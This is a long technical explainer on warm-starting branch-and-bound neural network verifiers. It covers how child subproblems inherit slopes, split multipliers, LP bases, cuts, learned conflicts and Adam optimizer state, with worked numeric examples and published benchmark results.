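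A verifier can have many sets of slopes, because it also computes intermediate bounds with backward passes. For example, the lower limit of a neuron in the third layer comes from a pass that starts at that neuron and goes back through the first two layers. The best slopes for this pass may not be the best ones for f, so α-CROWN can optimize a separate set for each limit. According to *Bound Options*, part of the documentation for auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, the default setting optimizes only the bounds of the last layer. With the intermediate bounds frozen, a child needs only the set of slopes for the final bound.

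By default, auto_LiRPA also saves α, β and the bound from the best iteration of a run, so a child does not have to inherit the values from a poor last step.

The child's bound can still be lower than the parent's. The library compares results only within a single run, and by default it starts saving them only halfway through. If a run of 50 iterations begins at the parent's bound and then gets worse, the library can return a bound below the parent's. Even if the verifier keeps the parent's bound whenever it is higher, the grandchildren would still inherit the α and β that produced the worse bound, unless the verifier also restored the parent's values.

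### Storage

A set of slopes for the final bound has at most one number per ReLU. OVAL's Base network has 3,172 ReLUs, so each set takes up to 12.7 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and the slopes for 100,000 open subproblems take up to about 1.3 gigabytes. The split multipliers add little, since the verifier stores only the multiplier, the neuron's position and the split's direction for each split. A verifier that bounds several outputs separately needs a set of slopes for each.

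Storing the slopes for the intermediate bounds would take far more space than storing those for the final bound. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the final bound uses 2,000 slopes. The second layer has 2,000 intermediate bounds, a lower and an upper one for each neuron, and the pass for each bound uses up to 1,000 slopes from the first layer, for a total of up to two million. Storing them all would take up to 8 megabytes per subproblem, or 800 gigabytes for 100,000 subproblems.

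auto_LiRPA has an option that makes all neurons in a layer share the same slopes when the library optimizes their limits. This reduces the two million slopes in the example to 2,000, if the lower and upper limits still have separate sets. The documentation recommends the option for very large models but says it makes the bounds slightly looser. They are looser because one set of slopes has to suit 1,000 different functions.

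### Starting the new multiplier at 0

Suppose that the verifier splits a neuron with A ≥ 0 and leaves the other neurons' limits as they were. In the parent, the weight on y was αA. The active child puts the same weight on y if A − β = αA, and the inactive child does so if β = αA. The matching values are therefore

β = (1 − α)A in the active child,

β = αA in the inactive child.

Both values are always nonnegative, so either is allowed. With either one, the rest of the backward pass runs exactly as it did in the parent, so the child's first bound equals the parent's. This follows algebraically from the table above.

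Neuron a in the example has A = 1. If k is the weight on a, the bound is

−|k + α₂ − 0.5| − |k − α₂| − 0.1(k + α₂) − 0.3.

At slopes (0.25, 0.25) the parent has k = 0.25 and a bound of −0.35. Splitting a and keeping α₂ = 0.25 gives these first bounds:

| Child | New β | Weight k | First bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0 | 1 | −1.925 |
| Active | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Inactive | 0 | 0 | −0.825 |
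| Inactive | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

When the split multiplier starts at 0, the active child gets the bound that the parent would have had with a slope of 1 on the split neuron, and the inactive child gets the bound for a slope of 0. The parent's optimization could have used either slope. If it found the best slope given the other parameters, neither child's bound can start above the parent's, and both start below it unless a slope of 1 or 0 was just as good.

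For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the drop also has a limit. The active child replaces αA·y with A·y, which is lower only for negative y, and by at most (1 − α)A|l|. The inactive child replaces αA·y with 0, which lowers it by at most αAu. In the example, these limits are 0.75 × 2.1 = 1.575 and 0.25 × 1.9 = 0.475. Both drops in the table equal these limits because the parent's linear function is constant over the box, so replacing the term lowers the minimum by the largest possible amount.

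The 1.575 already appeared in the section on Lagrangian decomposition, as the loss from fixing a as active without requiring a ≥ 0. The same thing happens in β-CROWN when β = 0, because the constraint is formally part of the problem but doesn't affect the bound until the optimizer raises β. In that section's notation, CROWN's multiplier for the neuron is ρ = −αA, so the matching β is the value that leaves ρ unchanged.

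The child then uses some of its iterations just to recover the parent's bound. The default learning rate for β in auto_LiRPA is 0.05 and falls by 2 percent per iteration. The default optimizer is Adam, whose steps are about as large as the learning rate while the gradient keeps its sign, so β needs about 18 iterations to get from 0 to 0.75. In this example, the child cannot improve on the parent's bound, because splitting a cannot raise the best bound above −0.35. A child that starts from the matching value is at its optimum from the first pass.

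Starting from β = 0 is sometimes better than starting from the matching value, because the parent's slope may be worse than 0 or 1 if its optimizer stopped early. For example, at slopes (0.9, 0.1) the parent's bound is −1.7, and the child where a is inactive starts at −0.81 with β = 0 but at −1.7 with the matching β = 0.9. The verifier could evaluate both with one more backward pass and keep the better one. Computing the matching value requires the parent's A for the split neuron, taken from the same iteration as the saved slopes. If the verifier has already chosen the next split, this means saving one more number per subproblem.

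### Why a negative coefficient is different

If A is negative, the parent uses the upper line, which gives y the weight A·u/(u − l). Keeping that weight would require a new multiplier of A|l|/(u − l) in the active child or A·u/(u − l) in the inactive child. Both values are negative, so neither is allowed.

Usually the child doesn't need a matching value, because the upper line's constant disappears with the split. That constant is negative when A is, so removing it raises the bound. For an input y between l and u, the child's function at β = 0 exceeds the parent's by

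|A|·|l|·(u − y)/(u − l) in the active child,

|A|·u·(y − l)/(u − l) in the inactive child.

Neither amount can be negative. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, l and u are exact over the whole input region, so the child's function is at least as high as the parent's at every input. Its minimum therefore cannot be lower than the parent's, and starting at β = 0 is safe.

Neuron c in the example has A = −1. At slopes (0.25, 0.25) and β = 0, its active child's function is −0.5x₁ + 0.15, which reaches its minimum of −0.35 at x₁ = 1, where c is at its upper limit and the gain is zero. The inactive child's function is 0.5x₁ + 0.15, which has the same minimum at x₁ = −1. Both children therefore start at the parent's bound, as they did when they inherited ρ.

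The guarantee is weaker in later layers because the backward pass replaces y with a linear function of earlier neurons and does not keep this function between l and u. The verifier may have computed u with slopes chosen to bound y, while the pass for f uses different slopes, so the function can exceed u. For inputs where it does, the gain in the active child becomes a loss. The bound can therefore drop there too, and no matching β exists to prevent it.

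How often the choice of starting value matters depends on which neurons a verifier splits. De Palma and colleagues introduced a branching rule, Upper Planet Bias, that scores each neuron by the upper line's contribution to the constant, which disappears after the split. This contribution is u|l|/(u − l) times the multiplier on that line. In the example, c scores 0.5, while a and b score 0. A verifier using this rule splits neurons with A < 0 before any others, and starting at β = 0 does little harm for these neurons. The rule takes about as much computation as one gradient pass through the network. In their tests, it performed comparably to filtered smart branching (FSB), which needs more computation because it tests candidates with CROWN-like passes.

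Such splits are also preferable because a drop at β = 0 is most likely on the splits that bring the least direct gain. When A is positive at the parent's optimum, the LP solution for that neuron lies on one of the triangle's lower edges, and therefore on the ReLU's graph. As the previous section showed, at least one child then cannot improve on the parent's best bound while the other limits stay fixed. A verifier that recomputes the intermediate bounds may still choose these splits for the tighter limits they give in later layers.

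Tighter limits can cause the same drop without a split. *Clip and Verify*, from the α,β-CROWN team at UIUC, presents two methods that use graphics processors to refine the input region and tighten limits at any layer. Suppose one of them raises a neuron's lower limit above 0 in the child because earlier splits exclude all negative values. The neuron becomes active, and if A ≥ 0 its weight jumps from αA to A, as it would after a split with β = 0. The backward pass accounts for the earlier splits only through their multipliers, so its bound may still cover inputs at which y is negative. The verifier can therefore treat the neuron as split, adding a multiplier for y ≥ 0 that starts at (1 − α)A. This is sound because y ≥ 0 holds throughout the child.

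### Multipliers for added constraints

Some verifiers add constraints to get tighter bounds than the triangle LP's optimum, and each constraint adds a multiplier that a child could inherit.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, built MN-BaB, which uses constraints on the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in one layer together. Such constraints exclude combinations of values that separate triangles allow. Each has a multiplier γ ≥ 0. At every ReLU layer, the backward pass makes three changes in order:

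1. It adds γ times the constraint's weights on the outputs to the output coefficients.
2. It replaces each output with a line, chosen by the sign of the new coefficient.
3. It adds the β terms for the splits and γ times the constraint's weights on the inputs.

A child covers part of its parent's region, so all of the parent's constraints remain valid in the child, and the parent's γ is an admissible start. If the child also keeps α and β, the matching values for the new split still apply, where A is now the coefficient after the first of the three changes. Resetting γ to 0 could lower the first bound, as with the added multipliers in Active Set.

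One of MN-BaB's branching rules scores each neuron by how strongly the γ multiplier terms act on its input and output, and splits the neuron with the highest score. A γ that is still far from its best value can therefore lead to a poor split as well as a loose bound.

MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, does not recompute the intermediate bounds up to and including the layer of the split neuron, because the split leaves them unchanged. The bounds in later layers can become tighter, so MN-BaB recomputes them with the same optimized procedure as the final bound. To save memory, all neurons in a layer share one set of parameters for their lower bounds and another for their upper bounds. Before optimizing in a subproblem, MN-BaB computes a bound with DeepPoly, a one-pass method that uses the same kind of lines as CROWN.

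GCP-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles cutting planes, accepts any linear constraint on the inputs, the outputs and the binary variables s of the MILP encoding, where s = 1 means a neuron is active and s = 0 means it is inactive. It originally took its cuts from a MILP solver. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that on large networks this solver may not return any cuts before time runs out.

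Their own method, BICCOS, derives cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Every undecided case then has at least one of them active, so the verifier can add

s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1

to all other subproblems. Inheritance passes values down from parent to child, but a cut also carries information from a finished branch to the rest of the tree.

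A subproblem can thus receive a cut that its parent never had. Starting the new cut's multiplier at 0 never loosens the bound, because a cut with multiplier 0 leaves the backward pass unchanged. Starting a new β at 0 can loosen it, because the split also replaces the neuron's line with one that is justified only by the split constraint, and β = 0 leaves that constraint out of the bound.

The original GCP-CROWN could not handle cuts containing an s that a split had already fixed. Zhou and colleagues changed the backward pass so that all subproblems can share one list of cuts, and each subproblem needs to store only its own multipliers and splits. They also considered rewriting the cuts for each subproblem, but this would take a lot of computation because every subproblem has different splits. They write μ for the multiplier of an active split and τ for that of an inactive split. Without cuts,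 their method reduces to β-CROWN, and μ and τ reduce to β.

Their theorem also shows how the matching start carries over. Let A be the output coefficient, including the cuts' contribution, and let q be the total weight that the cuts place on s. For an unstable neuron with A ≥ 0, the parent's bound is minimized over s between 0 and 1, so the s term contributes the smaller of q and 0. This term contributes q in the active child, where s is 1, and 0 in the inactive child, where s is 0, so neither child's contribution is lower than the parent's. With μ = (1 − α)A or τ = αA, and the parent's cut multipliers, the child's first bound is therefore at least the parent's. If q is not 0, one of the two children starts with a higher bound than the parent.

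The starting value matters for another reason in BICCOS, which uses μ and τ to simplify its cuts. A cut from a subproblem with 20 splits excludes only one very specific combination of states, so Zhou and colleagues try to remove the splits that the proof did not need. They keep every split with a positive multiplier and, among those with a multiplier of 0, remove the ones that raised the bound least when the verifier made them. They then recompute the bound with the remaining splits and accept the shorter cut only if the bound still proves the property.

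If a new multiplier starts at 0 and stays there, this is a useful hint that the split did not contribute, but only a hint, since the value reflects the current state of the optimization. With the matching start, most new multipliers would begin positive. If the optimizer stopped as soon as the bound became positive, it might leave a positive multiplier on a split that the proof did not need, and BICCOS would keep that split in the cut. The final check would still protect soundness, but the cuts could become longer and therefore weaker. A verifier that used the matching start would need another test, such as comparing the multiplier's size with its starting value.

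The cuts help on large networks. On two sets of image classifiers from the 2024 verification competition, BICCOS verified 125 and 140 properties, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN, and its average time was shorter on both.

### Other activation functions

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* describes GenBaB, which extends branch and bound in α,β-CROWN beyond ReLU. GenBaB covers functions such as sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU, and operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications inside LSTMs and vision transformers.

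Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes it linear in each child, but splitting a sigmoid at a point p leaves a shorter curve in each child that still needs a relaxation. The constraint also changes, from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ p in the upper child and from y ≤ 0 to y ≤ p in the lower one. The backward pass adds −β(y − p) in the upper child and β(y − p) in the lower one, so the multiplier contributes a constant as well as a weight on y.

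Inherited parameters fit a curve less well than they fit a ReLU. On a curve, the optimizer typically adjusts the point where a line touches it, and after the split that point may lie outside the child's interval. The parent's line is still valid in the child because it was valid on the parent's whole interval, but it may be far from the curve there. If the child keeps the parent's lines and starts the new β at 0, its first bound equals the parent's, whatever the sign of A. If it draws new lines and leaves β at 0, its first bound can be lower than the parent's. The new lines are closer to the curve inside the child's interval, but outside it they may lie on the wrong side of the parent's lines, and with β = 0 the pass does not exclude those inputs.

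How quickly β moves away from 0 depends on the settings. For a power-grid problem, Hugging Face's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* sets the learning rate to 0.5 for both α and β during branch and bound. With this setting, β can move ten times as far in one iteration as it can with the library's default.

### Input splits

A verifier that cuts the input box instead of splitting neurons needs no split multipliers, because the closed-form minimum over the smaller box already accounts for the cut. If the child keeps the parent's slopes and intermediate bounds, the verifier minimizes the same linear function over a smaller set, so the child's first bound cannot be lower than the parent's.

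But an input cut can narrow the limits of every neuron in the network, and a verifier gives up much of the benefit if it doesn't recompute them. Cutting the example's box at x₁ = 0 makes c stable in both halves. In the right half, a and b now range over [−1.1, 1.9], and in the left half over [−2.1, 0.9]. With these limits the first bounds are:

| Start | Left half, x₁ ≤ 0 | Right half, x₁ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
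| Inherited slopes (0.25, 0.25) | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| CROWN's rule with the new limits | 0.2 | 0 |

CROWN's rule sets the slopes to (0, 0) in the left half and (1, 1) in the right half. With these slopes, one pass proves the property in the left half, and the right half needs only a small improvement. The inherited slopes leave both halves at the parent's bound because they balance a term from c's upper line that the split removed.

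## What do verifiers that call an LP or MILP solver carry over?

A verifier that calls an LP solver can start a child from the parent's basis, a record of which constraints were tight at the parent's optimum. If the split only adds or tightens constraints, the solver can often reach the child's best bound in a few exact steps. The verifier loses much of this advantage when it also recomputes the intermediate bounds, because the new bounds change the coefficients of many constraints. Some verifiers also carry over proved facts, such as combinations of ReLU states that no counterexample can have.

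### What a basis is

In the example network, a, b and c are linear functions of the input, so the triangle LP has five variables: x₁, x₂ and the outputs h_a, h_b and h_c. Such an LP has an optimal solution at a vertex, a point where at least as many constraints are tight as there are variables. The optimum of −0.35 is at x = (0.1, 0), with h_a = h_b = 0 and h_c = 0.55. Five constraints are tight there:

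h_a ≥ 0,  h_a ≥ a,  h_b ≥ 0,  h_b ≥ b,  h_c ≤ 0.5c + 0.5.

This choice of tight constraints determines the basis. Solvers record the same choice by giving each inequality a slack variable, which measures how far the inequality is from being tight, and listing the variables that are not held at a bound.

Each tight constraint also has a multiplier. The solver finds the multipliers by writing f as a weighted sum of the constraints plus a constant:

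f = 0.75·h_a + 0.25·(h_a − a) + 0.75·h_b + 0.25·(h_b − b) + 1·(0.5c + 0.5 − h_c) − 0.35.

Every term before the constant is at least 0 wherever the constraints hold, so this equation proves f ≥ −0.35. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 also give the best slope found earlier, α = 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25).

A basis is dual feasible if all its multipliers have the right sign, which here means nonnegative. It is primal feasible if its vertex satisfies every constraint of the LP. A basis with both properties is optimal.

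### Why the dual simplex method can resume

The multipliers depend on f and on the coefficients of the tight constraints, but not on their constants. Tightening a bound changes only a constant, and a new constraint can enter with multiplier 0, so the parent's basis stays dual feasible in both cases. Klyuchikov, Hildebrand and colleagues (2025) show this for general LPs in *Robustifying networks for flow problems against edge failure*.

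*Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019) obtains a lower bound for each child before the solver's first step by putting the parent's multipliers into the child's dual objective. As with an inherited ρ, this bound cannot be below the parent's.

If the parent's solution satisfies the child's new constraints, it is already optimal for the child and needs no further optimization. In the example, this happens when the verifier splits neuron a, and both children keep the parent's bound of −0.35. With the new multiplier starting at 0, β-CROWN's initial bound for one of these children was −1.925.

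If the parent's solution violates a constraint, the dual simplex method repairs it by pivots. In each pivot, the solver

1. picks a violated constraint and raises its multiplier from 0,
2. adjusts the other multipliers so that the weighted sum still equals f,
3. stops when one of them reaches 0, and replaces that constraint by the new one.

The bound rises by the violation times the new multiplier. Take the active child of c, which adds the constraints c ≥ 0 and h_c ≤ c. The parent's solution has h_c = 0.55 and c = 0.1, so it violates the second constraint by 0.45. As the multiplier of h_c ≤ c grows to 1, the multiplier of the old upper line falls to 0, and the solver drops that line. The new equation is

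f = 0.5·h_a + 0.5·(h_a − a) + 0.5·h_b + 0.5·(h_b − b) + 1·(c − h_c) + 0.1.

One pivot has raised the bound from −0.35 to 0.1, the child's best value, and moved the slopes on a and b from 0.25 to 0.5. In the inactive child, the parent's solution violates h_c ≤ 0 by 0.55, and one pivot raises the bound to its best value, 0.2. The solver needs another pivot to find a point that also satisfies c ≤ 0, but the verifier can skip it because multipliers with the right signs give a valid bound after every pivot, and this bound is already positive.

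Supergradient methods start from the same −0.35 and approach these values in small steps. A pivot goes straight to the next kink of the dual function, but on a real network it requires solving linear systems with thousands of rows. This is partly why the GPU dual solvers for Lagrangian decomposition finished sooner than Gurobi, though with looser bounds.

The number of pivots is also a poor guide to solve time. In *Learning Warm Starts for the Simplex Method from Measured Solver Cost*, Parker, Ripsman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a good starting basis for new LPs from 25 problem classes. The predicted bases removed about two thirds of the dual simplex pivots but only about a third of the time. On the LPs where they traced individual pivots, early pivots from a cold start took 0.44 times as much work as late ones, and a good start mainly skips the early ones. A parent's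 basis is usually much closer to the child's optimum than a predicted basis would be, but the pivots that remain are probably also the ones that take more work.

### Why interior-point methods gain less

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, approach the optimum from inside the feasible region and keep every slack and multiplier strictly positive. They stop very close to the tight constraints. A split often cuts off this final point, and even when it does not, the nearby constraints allow only short steps. The solver first has to move back toward the interior, which uses up much of the work saved by reusing the parent's point. Each iteration also factorizes a matrix for the whole problem, while a simplex pivot exchanges a single column of the basis.

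*Simplex QP-based methods for minimizing a conic quadratic objective over polyhedra* (2017) compares a simplex-based method with a barrier method on problems unrelated to neural networks. The two performed similarly on single continuous problems with 200 variables. Inside branch and bound, where the simplex-based method could start from the parent's solution, it was 15 times faster, and almost 20 times faster on problems with 1,740 variables.

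Recent results on warm-started interior-point methods conflict. Parker and colleagues cite a 2026 study of power-flow problems by Suri and colleagues, who found that reported savings of 30 to 46 percent of iterations came from comparing warm starts with a start worse than the solver's default. Compared with the default, warm starts that supplied values for the variables but not the multipliers saved no iterations.

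*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses an interior-point solver to search for counterexamples in a nonconvex problem with exact ReLUs. It passes both the variables and the multipliers from parent to child, and reports speedups of up to an order of magnitude. After a ReLU split, the matrix that the solver factorizes differs from the parent's by a correction of rank at most 4, and the solver typically needs only a few steps. *E-Globe* gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN instead, so the speedup does not carry over to the triangle LP.

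### What BaBSR and Marabou keep between subproblems

BaBSR calls Gurobi to compute each subproblem's lower bound. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it creates one Gurobi model at the start and then updates the constraints to match each subproblem. This avoids rebuilding the model, but a child does not necessarily start from its parent's basis. After a model changes, Gurobi normally starts the next solve from the basis of the last LP it solved. BaBSR always picks the subproblem with the lowest bound next, so the last LP often belongs to a distant part of the tree.

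Keeping the parent's basis for each open subproblem would take little memory. For OVAL's Base network, the triangle LP has at most about 19,000 variables and constraints, and the solver needs two bits for each to record whether it is in the basis or at one of its limits. That is less than 5 kilobytes, compared with up to 12.7 kilobytes for a set of slopes. MILP solvers routinely keep such information. *A Unifying Complexity-Certification Framework for Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (2025) calls it standard for each node to retain the parent's tight constraints. For MILPs, though, the solver needs an extra step to turn these constraints into a basis for the child.

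Recomputing the intermediate bounds is a bigger obstacle, because the limits l and u appear in the coefficients of the triangle's upper line,

h ≤ u/(u − l)·y − u·l/(u − l).

One early split can therefore change the coefficients in thousands of constraints. The parent's multipliers solve an equation that contains the old coefficients. With the new coefficients, the same basis can give multipliers of the wrong sign.

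Suppose the output weight of c in the example were −3 instead of −1. The parent's vertex would be the same, with multipliers of 0.25 on h_a ≥ 0 and 0.75 on h_a ≥ a, and the same values for b. If the verifier then cuts the input box at x₁ = −0.25 and keeps the right-hand part, the slope of c's upper line rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The multipliers become −0.2 and 1.2, so the basis is no longer dual feasible. The vertex still satisfies all constraints, so the primal simplex method could continue from it, keeping the point feasible while repairing the multipliers. If a split also cuts off the parent's solution, neither the primal nor the dual simplex method can continue directly. Solvers can repair such a basis, for instance by moving a variable to its opposite bound, but they may then need many pivots.

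The variants of BaBSR that also compute their intermediate bounds with Gurobi discard the solver's state. They build a new model for each subproblem, one layer at a time, because this was faster than updating the old one. The tighter triangles can justify the extra time on small networks, but on a network with 4,804 ReLUs a single LP takes more than 2 seconds, so computing thousands of intermediate bounds this way is impractical. A verifier that freezes the intermediate bounds at the root avoids this problem, since each split then only adds constraints.

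In the opposite case, the constraints stay the same and the objective changes. For an image classifier with ten labels, the verifier has to rule out nine wrong labels, and De Palma and colleagues started each label's LP from the solution of the previous LP. That solution stays feasible, so the primal simplex method can continue from it.

Marabou, like its predecessor Reluplex, uses the simplex method differently. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints and then checks the ReLUs. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if the values violate a ReLU, the verifier adjusts that ReLU's input or output, and that it splits the ReLU after a set number of such repairs. The simplex search continues after either a repair or a split, so a child can resume the search where its parent stopped.

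Reluplex also relaxes the ReLU in a way that suits restarts. It replaces the triangle's upper line with just h ≤ u. Tightening u then changes a constant but no coefficients. However, the relaxation is much looser. In the example, h_c could be 1 instead of 0.55, which would make the bound −0.8 instead of −0.35.

### Reusing a whole search tree

SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver, can save its search tree and cuts and resume from them after the problem changes. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, tested this by reusing the saved state from one whole verification query in another, for example when the perturbation radius changes but the image stays the same. They did not test reuse from parent to child within a single tree.

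The method relies on the same property as the dual simplex restart. Write the LP at leaf i of the tree with equality constraints Gz = d, where the matrix G holds the coefficients and d the constants. Once the solver has an optimal basis for the leaf, it can write the bound as

Lᵢ(d) = πᵢ·d + kᵢ,

where πᵢ contains the multipliers and kᵢ comes from the variables held at their bounds. The multipliers don't depend on d, so Lᵢ(d) is a valid lower bound for the leaf whatever the new constants are. The leaves together cover every case, and the smallest Lᵢ(d) is therefore a lower bound for the new problem.

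In the example, let t be the number subtracted in a and b, which has been 0.1 so far. The root's basis gives the bound −0.3 − 0.5t. If t changes to 0.2, the new bound is −0.4, and the solver does not have to solve another LP.

A leaf with contradictory splits has an unbounded dual and therefore no optimal basis. For such leaves, *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2026) stores small multipliers that still prove a high enough bound, because smaller multipliers make the bound less sensitive to changes in the data.

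If G changes, the formula fails. The basis has different multipliers under the new coefficients, and the old πᵢ may no longer satisfy the conditions that make Lᵢ(d) a lower bound. Bosman and colleagues note that the solver can then keep the shape of the tree but has to solve the LPs again, and that the old bounds and cuts may be invalid. A different network changes G through its weights. A different radius changes only d if the MILP encoding keeps the same l and u, the constants that multiply the binary variables. A verifier that computes tight values of l and u for each radius would change G as well. Bosman and colleagues didn't use bound propagation, and they leave the effect of tighter encodings to future work.

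Their tests used three small fully connected MNIST networks, ten test images and a one-hour limit per query. They first ran all queries cold, then repeated them with the tree and cuts from a related query. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Change from the first query to the second | Network | Pairs | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger radius, both robust | mnist-net | 968 | 538 | 16 |
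| Larger radius, both robust | mnist-net_256x2 | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| Larger radius, both robust | mnist-net_256x4 | 164 | 503 | 21 |
| Smaller radius, both with counterexamples | mnist-net_256x2 | 120 | 142 | 731 |
| Different image | mnist-net | 79 | 1,333 | 218 |
| Different image | mnist-net_256x2 | 113 | 1,635 | 295 |
| Different image | mnist-net_256x4 | 39 | 1,804 | 65 |
| Different network | mnist-net_256x4 | 133 | 978 | 350 |

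The savings are largest between two robust queries, where the solver has to raise the bound in every leaf and the old tree already contains useful splits. When both queries had counterexamples, the warm start was slower in 116 of 120 pairs, probably because the solver needs to find only one counterexample and working through an old tree can delay that. Bosman and colleagues add that these queries were already quick to solve from a cold start.

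The paper's tables list 2,455 pairs over all categories. The warm start was faster in 1,843 of them, including 255 where the cold run had timed out, and slower in 212. The paper's conclusion gives different totals, with 300 newly solved queries and 301 slower ones. The tables also seem to omit failed attempts on timed-out queries, which makes the successes hard to interpret. The cold runs produced 474 timeouts, but the tables include only 191 pairs in which the solver retried a timed-out query from another radius, and all 191 succeeded.

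SYMPHONY is also a weak baseline, as Bosman and colleagues acknowledge. It lacks the specialized splitting rules of modern verifiers and the attacks they use to search for counterexamples, so a saved tree might help those verifiers much less.

### Inherited facts and inherited starting points

A basis, a set of slopes and a multiplier ρ are starting points. They affect how quickly the solver raises the bound, but not whether the bound is valid. A cut or a stored lower bound is established for a particular problem. Reusing it can remove part of the search without any bounding, but the verifier must know that it also holds for the new problem. For example, a cut that is valid for a small radius may exclude real counterexamples at a larger one.

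*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extended Marabou to reuse facts of this kind. Whenever Marabou proves that a subproblem contains no counterexample, it records the subproblem's splits as a conflict, a combination of ReLU states that cannot occur together in a counterexample. BICCOS expresses the same kind of fact as a linear cut.

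The conflicts stay valid for any query that refines the original. A refined query uses the same network, and its input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within those of the original. If an input violated the refined property while the network's neurons were in a conflict's states, it would also violate the original property in those states, which Marabou has already ruled out.

Marabou passes the conflicts to a SAT solver, a program for logical constraints on true-or-false variables. Suppose an inherited conflict rules out neurons 1 and 3 both being inactive. If both are inactive in a subproblem, the SAT solver finds a contradiction and Marabou discards the subproblem. If neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 3 is still undecided, the SAT solver infers that neuron 3 must be active, and Marabou adds the corresponding linear constraints, which can tighten the subproblem's LP.

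Input splits produce refined queries, because each child covers part of its parent's input region. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 queries about a neural controller for docking spacecraft. Marabou tried each query for 5 seconds. If it ran out of time, it cut the input region in half and passed all the conflicts found so far to both children, each with a time limit 1.5 times as long. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and Marabou solved all 491 queries instead of 489.

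They also searched for the largest radius at which an MNIST classifier is robust around a given image. Each query inherited conflicts only from queries with larger radii, whereas the robust pairs in the SYMPHONY study went from smaller radii to larger ones. With inherited conflicts, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and Marabou finished 185 of 1,000 images within the time limit instead of 160.

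The inherited conflicts rarely applied. In the spacecraft test, they led to an average of only 1.7 prunings or inferred states per query. In the radius test, the average was 8.2 for the whole search around an image, which takes many queries. One pruning near the root can remove a very large subtree, so the effect could still be large. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou to let it add and remove constraints between queries without encoding the network again. If only the incremental runs used this feature, part of the speedup comes from skipping that setup.

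Marabou's conflicts can include splits that the proof did not need. Removing these splits would make the conflicts shorter, so they would apply more often. BICCOS does this for its cuts, but Elsaleh and colleagues leave it to future work because it requires extra analysis.

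## Should a child also inherit the optimizer's step size and momentum?

Published verifiers pass the parent's parameters to the child but restart the step-size schedule, usually with a smaller first step. In a gradient method, a first step that is too large can undo much of what the child inherited. The verifiers probably also discard the optimizer's running averages, although their documentation doesn't mention this. The simplex method has no step size to inherit, because each pivot determines how far to move.

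### What the optimizer stores besides the parameters

α,β-CROWN and the supergradient solver for Lagrangian decomposition both normally use Adam, which has a learning rate that a schedule usually lowers during a run. Adam also keeps two running averages for each parameter and a count of its updates. The proximal solver has its weight η and can use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to the next one.

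A child cannot just continue its parent's learning-rate schedule. α,β-CROWN multiplies its learning rates by 0.98 after each iteration. If every child continued from its parent's last rate, ten generations of 50 iterations would reduce the rate to about 0.004 percent of its original value, and the parameters would barely move. The schedule therefore has to restart in each child, which requires choosing an initial rate.

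### Adam's first step

For a parameter with gradient g, Adam updates its two averages by

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,  v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and then changes the parameter by

learning rate × m̂/(√v̂ + 10⁻⁸), where m̂ = m/(1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

The constants are the usual defaults, and t counts the updates. The two divisions correct for both averages starting at 0. At t = 1 they give m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the step is the learning rate times g/|g|. Gradients of 0.9 and 0.0009 both move their parameters by the full learning rate. A parameter moves less only if its gradient is 0 or not much larger than 10⁻⁸.

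Large first steps are useful far from the best values but harmful close to them. The root problem of the example has the bound

−|α₁ + α₂ − 0.5| − |α₁ − α₂| − 0.1(α₁ + α₂) − 0.3,

with its best value, −0.35, at slopes (0.25, 0.25). Both absolute values are 0 there. Software for automatic differentiation normally takes the derivative of an absolute value at 0 to be 0, which leaves a gradient of −0.1 for each slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient ascent would lower each slope by 0.01, and the bound would fall to −0.368. Adam lowers each slope by 0.1, and the bound falls to −0.53. If rounding had left the slopes slightly below 0.25, the gradient would be 0.9, and Adam would raise both slopes to 0.35, for a bound of −0.57.

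The learning rate falls by 2 percent per iteration. After the step to −0.53, the next five bounds are −0.41, −0.45, −0.47, −0.43 and −0.35, so Adam has used six updates to return to where it started. The slopes overshoot because m stays positive for a while after they pass 0.25.

A learning rate of 0.01 makes the loss ten times smaller, but the return still takes six updates. The gradient in this example depends only on which side of the kink the slopes are on, so Adam follows the same path at a tenth of the scale.

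### Keeping the best bound

An optimizer can save the best bound it has computed, together with the parameters that produced it. If the starting point is included in that comparison, the child's result cannot be worse than its starting bound. In the example, the optimizer would return −0.35 and the slopes (0.25, 0.25). The six updates would still be wasted, and they make up almost a third of the 20 iterations that Wang and colleagues ran per subproblem.

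α,β-CROWN, however, saves nothing in the first half of a run, which excludes the inherited start. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, a reference page for the tool's MATLAB interface, gives efficiency as the reason. Saving means copying all the parameters of every subproblem that improves, but the inherited start would be cheap to save, because nearly all of its values are already in the parent's record.

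Early stopping limits the waste. By default, α,β-CROWN ends a run after 10 iterations without improvement, so a child that starts at its best values uses about 10 iterations instead of 50. But early stopping can also end a run too early if the verifier measures improvement against the best bound so far and the child needs more than 10 iterations to recover from its first step.

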